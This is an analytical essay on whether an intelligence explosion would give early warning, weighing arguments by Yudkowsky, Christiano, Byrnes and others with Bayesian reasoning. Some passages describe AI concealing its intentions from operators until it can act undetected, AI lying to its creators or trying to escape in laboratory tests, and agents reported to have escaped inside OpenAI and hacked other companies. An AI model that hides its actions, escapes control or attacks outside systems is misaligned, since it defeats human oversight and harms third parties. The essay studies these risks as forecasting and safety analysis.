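# Can We Expect Warning Signs Before an Intelligence Explosion?

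## What an intelligence explosion is and what would count as an early signal

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. Nobody has observed one. Researchers disagree about whether the process could sustain itself, and those who think so have argued since at least 2008 about whether the world would get any warning.

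The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than its makers could. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

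That conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good tacitly assumes the step repeats, with one AI building a second, the second building a third, and so on. But each round could bring a smaller gain or take longer than the last, and then the process would peter out. Ord uses the term *recursive self-improvement* for the loop in general, whether humans do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether the gains explode or fizzle. By this broad definition, AI companies already run such a loop, and its existence does not mean that an explosion has begun.

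Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, found a 1962 passage in which Good also described steps toward his ultraintelligent machine. Good proposed starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, and one with that of the baby Newton only a small percentage more again. The step from ordinary infant to genius is so small that it would give little warning. Good's guess for the whole sequence was 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate for the ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years.

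*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, offers a working definition suited to present systems. It defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. This requires only AI that is good enough at AI research and development (R&D), whereas Good's machine had to outdo people at everything. Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over AI R&D before most other work, because it is largely digital and has many clear measures of success. An explosion could therefore start while machines still cannot do many ordinary jobs. They acknowledge that the definition does not settle which advances to count or how long the compression must last.

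Once a company has a system that can do an expert AI researcher's job, it can run as many copies as its computing power allows. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write). A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would fill a researcher's eight-hour day, so OpenAI's capacity is equivalent to a workforce of 20 million. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's, and it measures hours of labour, not useful results.

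Those copies then look for better training methods and more efficient code. If they get the same system to run on half the computing power, the company can run twice as many copies almost immediately. They may also train a more capable system, whose copies are better researchers. Either way, the next round starts with more research labour than the last. Better chips would help too, but they depend on years of manufacturing and construction, so Chan and colleagues concentrate on software.

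Several frictions work against this feedback loop. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, and extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Experiments use up computing power, and training uses up data. A few tasks that resist automation could hold up all the rest, and some processes are slow, such as training runs, which can take three months or more. Much depends on the *returns to research effort*, r. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues think the loop could overcome the frictions, though they call the evidence preliminary and mixed. They also judge that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion.

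### Terms for talking about warning

*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers use "fast" and "slow" for very different lengths of time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as summarised by AI Impacts, defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Tom Davidson, who models AI progress, predicted about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Some people had called that kind of path slow, which Davidson considers a misnomer, and it would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. The blog Astral Codex Ten compared it to skiing down Mount Everest, where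 the slope is continuous but the descent is still terrifying.

A *milestone* is a step that someone names in advance and that people can check has happened. A *precursor* is an earlier, weaker system that shares most of a later system's technology, as the bicycle shares its wheels, frame and steering with the motorcycle. An *early signal* is an observation, available before the explosion, that is more likely if an explosion is coming (or coming fast) than if not, just as a barometer is more likely to fall if a storm is coming. *Lead time* is the time between the early signal and the point after which a response is too late. In a house fire, it is the time between the smoke alarm going off and the stairs becoming impassable.

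Milestones and early signals are easy to mix up. A child's first step is a milestone, but nearly all children take one, so it is almost no help in predicting which of them will become sprinters.

### Three questions that look like one

The question "Will there be warning signs?" has at least three meanings. The first is whether weaker systems or partial forms of automation must come before an explosion. The second is whether anyone in a position to act could see these intermediate steps in time and recognise them as precursors. The third is whether the steps would look different before a fast takeoff than before a slow one.

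Earthquakes show that a warning sign can exist without being recognizable at the time. About half of California's biggest earthquakes had foreshocks, according to the American Geosciences Institute. But the US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *Foreshocks, aftershocks* that nobody can identify an earthquake as a foreshock until a larger one has followed in the same area. USGS puts the chance that an earthquake will be followed by a larger one nearby within a week at about 5%.

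Earthquake size is the counterpart here to speed in AI. *Foreshocks Are Not Predictive of Future Earthquake Size* (Page, Felzer and Michael, 2014) describes the standard model, in which one earthquake can trigger others, but their magnitudes follow the same distribution regardless of the first one's size. Under this model, a tremor raises the odds of another earthquake without indicating how large it will be. Seismologists have not settled the question, and a later analysis of global earthquake activity, reported by Eos, found that smaller earthquakes are sometimes predictive of larger ones.

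AI could go the same way. Historians might be able to find every intermediate step, even though none of them was useful to anyone beforehand. Or people might see the steps clearly as they happen but be unable to tell from them whether the takeoff will last three years or three weeks.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why the speed of takeoff matters a great deal in practice. In a gradual takeoff, people would see that something enormous was happening before the situation became desperate, and they would have time to test systems slightly below human level and involve governments. In a sudden takeoff, the AI would arrive while most people still thought it was thirty years away, and any safety method would have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error. This contrast assumes that people would recognise a gradual takeoff while it was happening.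 Whether they would is the second question above, and it needs a separate answer.

### How much a signal should move a forecast

Saying that a signal is "more likely if an explosion is coming" invites the question of how much more likely, and what to do with the number. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

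The *prior odds* are the probability, before an observation, that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the two gives the *posterior odds*, the odds after the observation.

In the barometer example, with invented numbers, storms come on 10 days in every 100, so the prior odds of a storm are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The barometer falls before 80% of storms, but it also falls on 20% of calm days. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, which is 4. After a fall, the odds are therefore 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. Counting days gives the same result, because in 100 days the barometer falls before 8 storms and on 18 calm days, and 8 out of 26 is about 31%. A fall in a decent barometer roughly triples the probability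 of a storm, but a storm is still less likely than not.

The absence of a warning sign is also evidence, and how reassuring it is depends on how reliably the sign would have appeared before the event. A steady barometer precedes 20% of storms and 80% of calm days, a ratio of one quarter, and it lowers the chance of a storm to just under 3%. If the barometer fell before only a quarter of storms, a steady reading would mean very little.

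The ratio also depends on which two hypotheses are being compared. The same barometer reading might be four times as likely before a storm as before calm weather, but equally likely before a violent storm and a mild one, so it would be a good reason to take an umbrella but no reason to board up the windows.

### From argument to measurement

The debate over warning took shape in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their blogs about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world. He then described Douglas Engelbart, who had come close to trying this in real life. Engelbart's team showed the public its first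 computer mouse in 1968 but had lost most of its funding by the early 1970s. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, while Yudkowsky emphasised how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) revived the gradualist side by arguing that slightly worse versions of powerful AI would come first and would already transform the world. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this, Yudkowsky agreed that there would be precursors but denied that they had to come early or have much visible effect. The two struggled to find a prediction on which they differed, because both expected steady trends for the time being, so almost everything they could observe in the meantime had a likelihood ratio near 1. They eventually bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.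 Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that such a win might move him from a 30% to a 50% chance of a hard (sudden) takeoff, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. OpenAI announced a gold-medal-level result in July 2025. Google's Deep Think also did well at the olympiad, though an analyst at the research group Epoch AI thought its performance only realised potential that was already latent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model released before the contest, could solve one of its medium-difficulty problems when given four attempts.

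During 2025 and 2026, much of the effort moved from argument to measurement. The research organisation METR began tracking the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a system completes half the time. Ho and Whitfill estimated r from historical data on AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI started to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026 AI did 1% of Anthropic's R&D work with people supervising it only at a high level, and that by August the figure was 26%. They ask governments to consider making such reporting compulsory, partly to detect the onset of an explosion. Detecting the onset may not be enough, however, because they also write that the window for action may close once an explosion begins. A measure that changes only at that point would not provide an early signal.

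## The case that no warning need come

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing about the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded 10% of the time. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others react, and sees only other people appearing calm.

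People who hesitate when they see smoke will leave when a fire alarm rings, even though, as Yudkowsky remarks, an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. He cannot remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. An alarm gets people to leave because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody risks looking foolish by going.

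Yudkowsky argues that nothing short of a running artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, will do this for AI. One reason is that observers can always argue about what an AI achievement means. When a machine does something that people thought would take general intelligence, either AI has advanced or the task was easier than it looked. The first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Chess was one such task, and Yudkowsky thinks Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 taught people more about chess than about AI. He took AlphaGo, the Go program built by the AI company DeepMind, more seriously because its methods were more general. But nobody can observe a thousand Earths and count how often a computer wins at Go ten years before AGI, so anyone who wants to can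 dismiss the result.

Another reason is that leading researchers had, in effect, already published their criteria for an alarm. They would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with their current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, and when their systems impressed them as intelligent in conversation. Yudkowsky replies that companies pay frontier engineers to do whatever is still difficult, so the work will feel hard until AGI arrives. At one conference he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, and one named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was 50 to 60%, and a few months later a new result reached about 70%.

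Even inventors can be badly wrong about how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. (Yudkowsky has since given Wright's figure as a thousand years.) Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a fission chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he produced one three years later. Yudkowsky picked these examples because the experts were wrong, and he doesn't say how many inventors saw their success coming.

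Events in 2026 partly tested the social part of the argument. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted a member of Congress who wanted to ban it. Evidently people in senior positions can now say such things in public. Yudkowsky had allowed that the signs might become blatant enough "very soon before the end" to make such talk acceptable. He also expected the disagreement to continue, and it has. Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes*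 (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sees "zero chance" of AI ending humanity. Events so far are consistent with Yudkowsky's prediction, but it is hard to refute because he allowed for open alarm near the end without specifying how near.

### A modest claim and a strong one

Yudkowsky does not deny that there may be early signals, but he writes that people will always be able to argue about them. "No warning" can therefore mean either that nothing guarantees an early signal or that no early signal will come. Someone who is 80% confident that a signal will come can still accept the first, weaker claim.

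In the fire alarm essay, Yudkowsky is sure that no sign will convince everybody. He is less sure that outsiders will see little evidence at all. He gives only "a significant chunk" of probability to a secret project that stays hidden until it has succeeded, as the Manhattan Project did until Hiroshima.

Even if only some intelligence explosions would come without warning, the absence of warning signs should reassure us less. If signs came before only half of all explosions, their absence could at most halve the odds of one.

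### Most of the technology, little of the effect

Yudkowsky makes a fuller argument about the technology itself in his 2021 exchange with Christiano, where he comments line by line on Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*. He grants that Christiano's slightly worse AI will exist, at least in the sense that historians will be able to find one, but he calls the inference from its existence to a transformed world "massively invalid".

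He argues that technology need not translate smoothly into ability, or ability into effects on the world. Suppose a powerful AI depends on twenty insights and an earlier system contains nineteen of them. The earlier system is a precursor with 95% of the technology, but it need not have 95% of the later system's intelligence, or even 10% of its impact.

An AI's circumstances can also turn a small gain in ability into a large change in its effects. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious if it wants to avoid being caught. A slightly better AI that can hide everything has good reason to act, so its behaviour goes from harmless to dangerous. Regulation can similarly make an AI's effects a poor guide to its ability. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes very little, because regulation delays vaccines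 more than design does.

Self-improvement is another reason a warning might not come. Yudkowsky sketches an AI that a company uses on a dozen internal projects, where it helps a little with building smaller AIs. The company applies the next version to its own design, likes the result and gives it ten times the computing power. That version builds something far more general, which learns to conceal itself. He compares such feedback to a nuclear pile, in which a tiny increase in the neutron multiplication factor can turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. Yudkowsky insists that this story is only an example of how a precursor with 95% of the technology could exist without there being one that has 95% of the impact.

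One coherent scenario of that kind is enough for the modest claim, because it shows that gradual technical progress does not guarantee gradual effects. The strong claim requires Yudkowsky to show that powerful AI will probably behave this way, and for that he relies on historical cases.

### The historical cases

The strongest evidence is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech", but they have less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. Adding fairly few genes turned an ape into an animal that could eventually build nuclear reactors. So for at least one kind of mind, a small change in design brings a huge gain in generality.

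Christiano answers that evolution did not select animals for usefulness. Traits that nobody is optimising can change abruptly, but AI companies optimise directly for usefulness, so it should grow more steadily. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, because it gives a reason why AI might be different without showing how its usefulness would grow. That is fair, but the same objection applies to the chimpanzee comparison, which is a single case. Humans also needed thousands of years of accumulated knowledge before they could build a reactor, and AI systems start with much of that knowledge. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concede that language and science may have been thresholds for humans without being thresholds for AI. They write this in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the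 online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none of them was an aeroplane that flew 80% slower. A machine without enough lift and power stays on the ground, so ability can go from nothing to something in one step. The Flyer is a good example of such a surprise, but it doesn't illustrate sudden impact well, because its effect on the world took much longer. By Yudkowsky's own account, esteemed intellectuals were still calling heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wrights flew. Someone who missed every sign before 1903 still had years to adapt.

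AlphaGo is a closer example. It broke the trend in Go with technology that added only a little to what AI researchers already had. *The Problem*, a MIRI statement by Bensinger and colleagues (2025), describes how Go programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Christiano suspected that the jump had more to do with money. Individual programmers used to work on Go, until a large team at DeepMind took it over, and he guessed that playing strength plotted against research spending would look smooth. He admitted that he did not know the details, and Yudkowsky had no strong prediction about that curve either. If Christiano is right, the jump came from a rich company entering a neglected field, which is less likely to happen with general AI because so many companies already spend heavily on it.

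Yudkowsky also points out that no cryptocurrency with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year earlier and handled 10% as many transactions, so the last missing idea can matter more than all the others together. But although Bitcoin had no weaker predecessor to serve as a warning, it began with a handful of users and took years to matter, which gave anyone watching it plenty of time to react. It would be a good model for AI only if the finished AI system also took years to spread, and Yudkowsky expects the opposite.

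Yudkowsky's last example, about how people respond to events, is the attacks of September 11, 2001. There was no news story one-tenth as large a year earlier. Even if someone had earlier flown a small plane into a building and killed 100 people, he says, the world would not have reacted one-thirtieth as strongly. The example is a weak guide to technology, because the hijackers planned for surprise and nobody plans an engineering trend that way. The attacks also had precursors. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in 1998 and an American warship in 2000, and neither attack produced anything like the later response. So September 11 is better evidence that people ignore signals than that signals fail to appear.

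These cases refute any rule that a nearly complete technology must have a large share of its final effect. They cannot show how often the rule fails, because Yudkowsky chose cases in which the effect jumped. He writes that he has trouble thinking of a clear case where the rule holds, but a proper estimate would require a list of technologies chosen without regard to whether they jumped.

### World output on trend until the end

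In the same exchange, Yudkowsky also made a forecast that goes well beyond the modest claim. He expects the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. He expects no intermediate period of 30% growth, and no four-year period in which output doubles first.

His main reason is that technology is often not what limits growth. Governments that wanted to double output could already open their borders and allow more housing, but they choose not to. Flawless machine translation would not remove the legal barriers to trade and foreign hiring, and an AI that could build houses would still need permission to build them. Prototypes are also far more advanced than the products in use, so a laboratory could have a system capable of ending the world while businesses were still adopting much earlier versions. He therefore expects world output to stay near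 its trend until there is an AI that can act without anyone's permission.

If Yudkowsky is right, economic growth is useless as an early signal. People would see ordinary growth both shortly before the end and if no explosion were coming, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But the obstacles he lists limit AI's effect on the rest of the economy. A company doesn't need a building permit to let an AI write its code or run its experiments, so his argument gives little reason to expect AI R&D automation to stay invisible too.

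The forecast can also be proved wrong before an intelligence explosion. Christiano described a world in which companies spend trillions of dollars a year on AI research, mostly in the hope of future profit, and probably have revenues in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, so it is a rare near-term test between his view and Christiano's.

### A method that nobody has invented yet

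Yudkowsky's argument does not specify what sort of system would make the jump. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the algorithms of the human brain, does not think large language models will ever reach superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain. He expects it to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, which he thinks somebody will discover sooner or later.

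Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. Humans have used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks language models lack this core and that companies make up for it with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

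This would make progress in language models a poor guide to what is coming, because they would not share the part of the dangerous system's technology that matters. The new method would look like a minor academic subfield until very late. Byrnes compares it to probabilistic programming, which has a few niche uses and some enthusiasts, but most people in AI ignore it. He thinks that once the new method did something clearly impressive, superintelligence might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work. The scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes puts the calendar time at two years at most, and possibly less than a week if a single training run achieves all of the remaining progress.

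On this account, the gap is so short because the two kinds of system learn differently. A language model imitates human text, which makes it useful early, but Byrnes thinks imitation can't take it beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go without human games. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level takes little more. Good language models shorten the visible period further, because the new method will attract little attention until it can do something they can't.

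Several other signals would disappear. Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a human-level system. If he is right, nobody would need to build a giant data centre or earn revenue to pay for one. The developers would have more important work than turning each version into a product, and superintelligence might arrive while they were still testing.

His takeoff does not depend on recursive self-improvement either. In his scenario, human researchers find the method, and the critical step has already happened by the time the AI is excellent at AI research. The first part of the takeoff would not be an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition, because AI would not be driving it. A government that tracked how much research AI does at the big companies could therefore miss it.

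Such a powerful method could exist without anyone having found it yet, because some ideas are simple in hindsight but very hard to find. Byrnes responds to the argument, which he associates with Christiano, that someone would already have found it. He agrees that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he names some that did, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat in 2025. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

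The examples of the suitcase and the baseball bat give his argument little support, because nobody was spending billions on improving them. The cortex is a better example, because it shows that there is a powerful learning algorithm that AI researchers do not understand. But it leaves open whether the distance from the first useful version to the full one is short, which is what most of the dispute in the comments under his post is about.

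The first commenter, called Ryan in the thread, argues that weaker versions of the new method would come first. Because these would be inefficient, they would first be useful on huge computing clusters, and developers would combine them with language models. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He also denies that a simple idea must be quick to develop. The core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet it took many years of work to get this far. He estimates that even in Go, moving from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

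Byrnes replies that mixing in imitation would probably hurt, because a language model trained on a puzzling remark learns to repeat it, whereas a person would ask what it means. He adds that his 30 person-years begin only when the method outdoes language models, so his view allows for a long period of weak versions before that. He also compares language models to the older Go programs and the new method to AlphaGo. Ryan points out that, under this analogy, language models would first automate a substantial share of human work, and a successor would then use vast computing resources for a year or two, which is quite different from a brain in a basement.

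Another commenter argues that evolution can only keep changes that help at the time. If the brain's algorithm consists of, say, twenty innovations, each must have been useful when it appeared, so researchers who find only some of them should get something that works. The commenter admits that one innovation could still account for most of the value. Someone else replies that engineers developed the modern steam engine from simpler ones that worked, but a person who copies it part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. The main question seems to be whether an incomplete copy of the brain's algorithm is useful, because lead time depends on it. None of the participants has an experiment that would settle this.

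Events since then have weakened one of Byrnes's premises, that language models would remain research aids in the same category as programming libraries and Google. Anthropic's figure of 26% of R&D work with only high-level human supervision is hard to reconcile with that. Common Dreams reported that in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with the company's model Claude. Language models that contribute to such research may well help to find the next method, in which case there would be more warning signs beforehand. Byrnes has said he would not much care if they did, because his concern is what happens after the discovery. In July 2026 he added a note to the post defending his estimate of how little work the new method would need.

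Of these writers, Byrnes comes closest to the strong claim, expecting "essentially no warning". But this follows only if language models stall, the missing algorithm is simple, and its early versions are useless. Even then there would be something to observe, because he thinks the algorithm will come from researchers who publish toy models openly. It would be hard, though, to tell which of those models mattered.

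### What Yudkowsky and Soares have said since 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its accompanying material, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly defend the modest claim. On the supplement page *Will there be warning shots?*, they answer "Maybe", and write that a clear warning may never come and that people may respond badly if it does. On thresholds they answer "Probably", though they say nobody knows how far away the thresholds are. They consider a fast takeoff fairly likely, but say their case for danger does not depend on it. They come closest to the strong claim in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, where they see "a strong chance" that nobody will know the timing until it is too late for an international response.

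Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument now concerns warning signs that have already appeared. They recall people saying around 2010 that the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". Each incident was easy to discount because the AI tried to escape only occasionally, or in a contrived test, or might have been playing a role. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clear disaster to come from a fairly weak AI, since a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes. They think companies could then blame the AI's weakness and call for smarter systems. They compare this with COVID, which did not lead governments to ban the riskiest research on viruses even though a laboratory leak was a serious possibility.

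A year after the book appeared, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) gave a longer list, which included AI agents that got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Soares told Exame that such incidents are signs of the problem, and that today's AIs are safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity.

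These incidents count against the broadest form of the strong claim. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that early AI safety arguments often assumed a quick passage from "seems fine" to "we lose", and that this assumption now looks weaker. The prediction that warnings will fail to produce action has held up better, and others share it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* assesses possible events, such as an AI-caused pandemic or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, against several criteria, including whether the warning would come early enough to allow a reaction. It concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will lead to an appropriate response.

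Most of the signs on these lists, however, are evidence of misbehaviour, while an intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in AI progress. An AI that breaks into another company's servers shows that its developers do not fully control it, but the break-in is much weaker evidence about whether AI research is about to accelerate. An explosion could also begin with systems that had never misbehaved in public.

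## The case that weaker AI visibly changes the world first

Christiano expects AI to transform the economy, in full view, well before any AI could take over the world. In *Takeoff speeds*, he argues that incredibly powerful AI will arrive in a world where weaker systems are already causing upheaval and most people are probably alarmed. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build than the thing itself, so AI that is merely very powerful will be possible before AI that is incredibly powerful.
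2. Many developers will be trying to make AI as useful as they can, so one of them will build the slightly worse version once it is possible.
3. The slightly worse version will have nearly as large an effect on the world.
4. Weaker AI will therefore have transformed the world before incredibly powerful AI arrives.

Much of this case rests on the profit motive. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have raised half as much, trained an AI that would merely transform the world, and made enormous profits for six months. The world can jump straight from weak AI to overwhelming AI only if every investor misses that chance.

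Yudkowsky uses the examples of chimpanzees, the Wright brothers and Bitcoin to challenge Christiano's claim that a slightly worse version of something has nearly as large an effect. Christiano considers several other ways his argument could fail. AI might be useless without some secret ingredient, but he thinks few past technologies worked like that. It might improve radically once it is general enough to learn anything, but generality is so useful that he expects developers to accept higher costs or lower speed to get it while their systems are still weak. And although AI will improve itself, he expects an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before one that is great at it.

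Yudkowsky replied that "before" need not mean years before. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time on an evolutionary scale. He guessed that the equivalent for AI would be a month, or possibly an hour. Christiano's argument is about the order of events, so estimating the lead time requires a further argument about speed.

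Christiano calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to the historical pattern, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if a four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling, and he expects the same pattern at lower speeds, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. An economy that doubles in n years grows on average by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year, which gives these rates:

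| Doubling time | Average annual growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly today's world economy) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

He predicts that growth will average 19% for about four years before it reaches 100% in any single year. That would be hard to overlook, since 19% is nearly seven times the present rate.

Christiano also says that a slower takeoff means larger effects sooner. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way, the economy would already be growing explosively by 2038 in a slow takeoff, whereas in a fast one 2038 would look much like today. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because the date of superintelligence isn't fixed. A gradual takeoff might start at about the same time as a sudden one and finish later.

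People have drawn strong conclusions about AI timelines from economic growth. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, describes being told that anyone who saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 must see nearly a 50% chance of 8% world growth by 2025. Others told him that such AI must be at least five years away, because otherwise it would already be adding to growth. Both inferences assume a slow takeoff, but Christiano's own estimate leaves a one in three chance that a takeoff would come without a four-year doubling of world output first. On that estimate, ordinary growth is about a third as likely just before a takeoff as when none is coming. Seeing ordinary growth should therefore lower someone's estimate that a takeoff is about to happen only from 50% to 25%.

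Smooth progress in AI doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff by this test either. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises the objection that AI could improve steadily for years and then raise output all at once. One reply uses a model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100 units, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100 units to 300 and the total goes from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, the total grows from about 101 to 200, just short of doubling. Ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference.

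But the result depends heavily on the tripling. If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from 12.5 units to 125, and there is far less to see beforehand:

| Year | Growth in total output if AI output triples yearly | Growth in total output if AI output grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth year before the doubling | 2.4% | 0.01% |
| Third year before | 7.1% | 0.1% |
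| Second year before | 20% | 1.1% |
| Year before | 50% | 11% |
| Year of the doubling | 100% | 100% |

AI output grows smoothly and exponentially in both columns, but only the tripling case comes close to a four-year doubling. In the tenfold case, the only economic warning is one year of very strong growth.

### Why Christiano discounts the chimpanzee comparison

Christiano considers the jump from chimpanzees to humans the best argument for a fast takeoff. He replies that evolution was not selecting for usefulness. Chimpanzees' daily lives depend on skills other than science and technology, so there could easily have been simple changes that would have made them much better inventors but that evolution did not favor. Evolution also does not select traits because they will help a species later. And it works mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even though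 a group that accumulates knowledge can take over the planet.

Astral Codex Ten compares the jump from chimpanzees to humans to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When the chief executive finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. That could happen only at a company that had neglected profit for years, and AI companies are not like that. If a trivial change would make their product ten times better, they will look for it and make it. The blog was persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison should not count for much.

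*Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives reasons to doubt Christiano's answer. The answer works only if simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and if AI developers are reliable at finding the equivalent changes in their own systems. The essay puts the probability of the first at roughly 50% and the second at roughly 30%.

The doubts it raises about chimpanzees come partly from research on how skills spread. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time. On average, the skill is then copied about ten times before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it is copied about twenty times. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more useful, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. If AI has similar thresholds, optimising for usefulness would not remove them.

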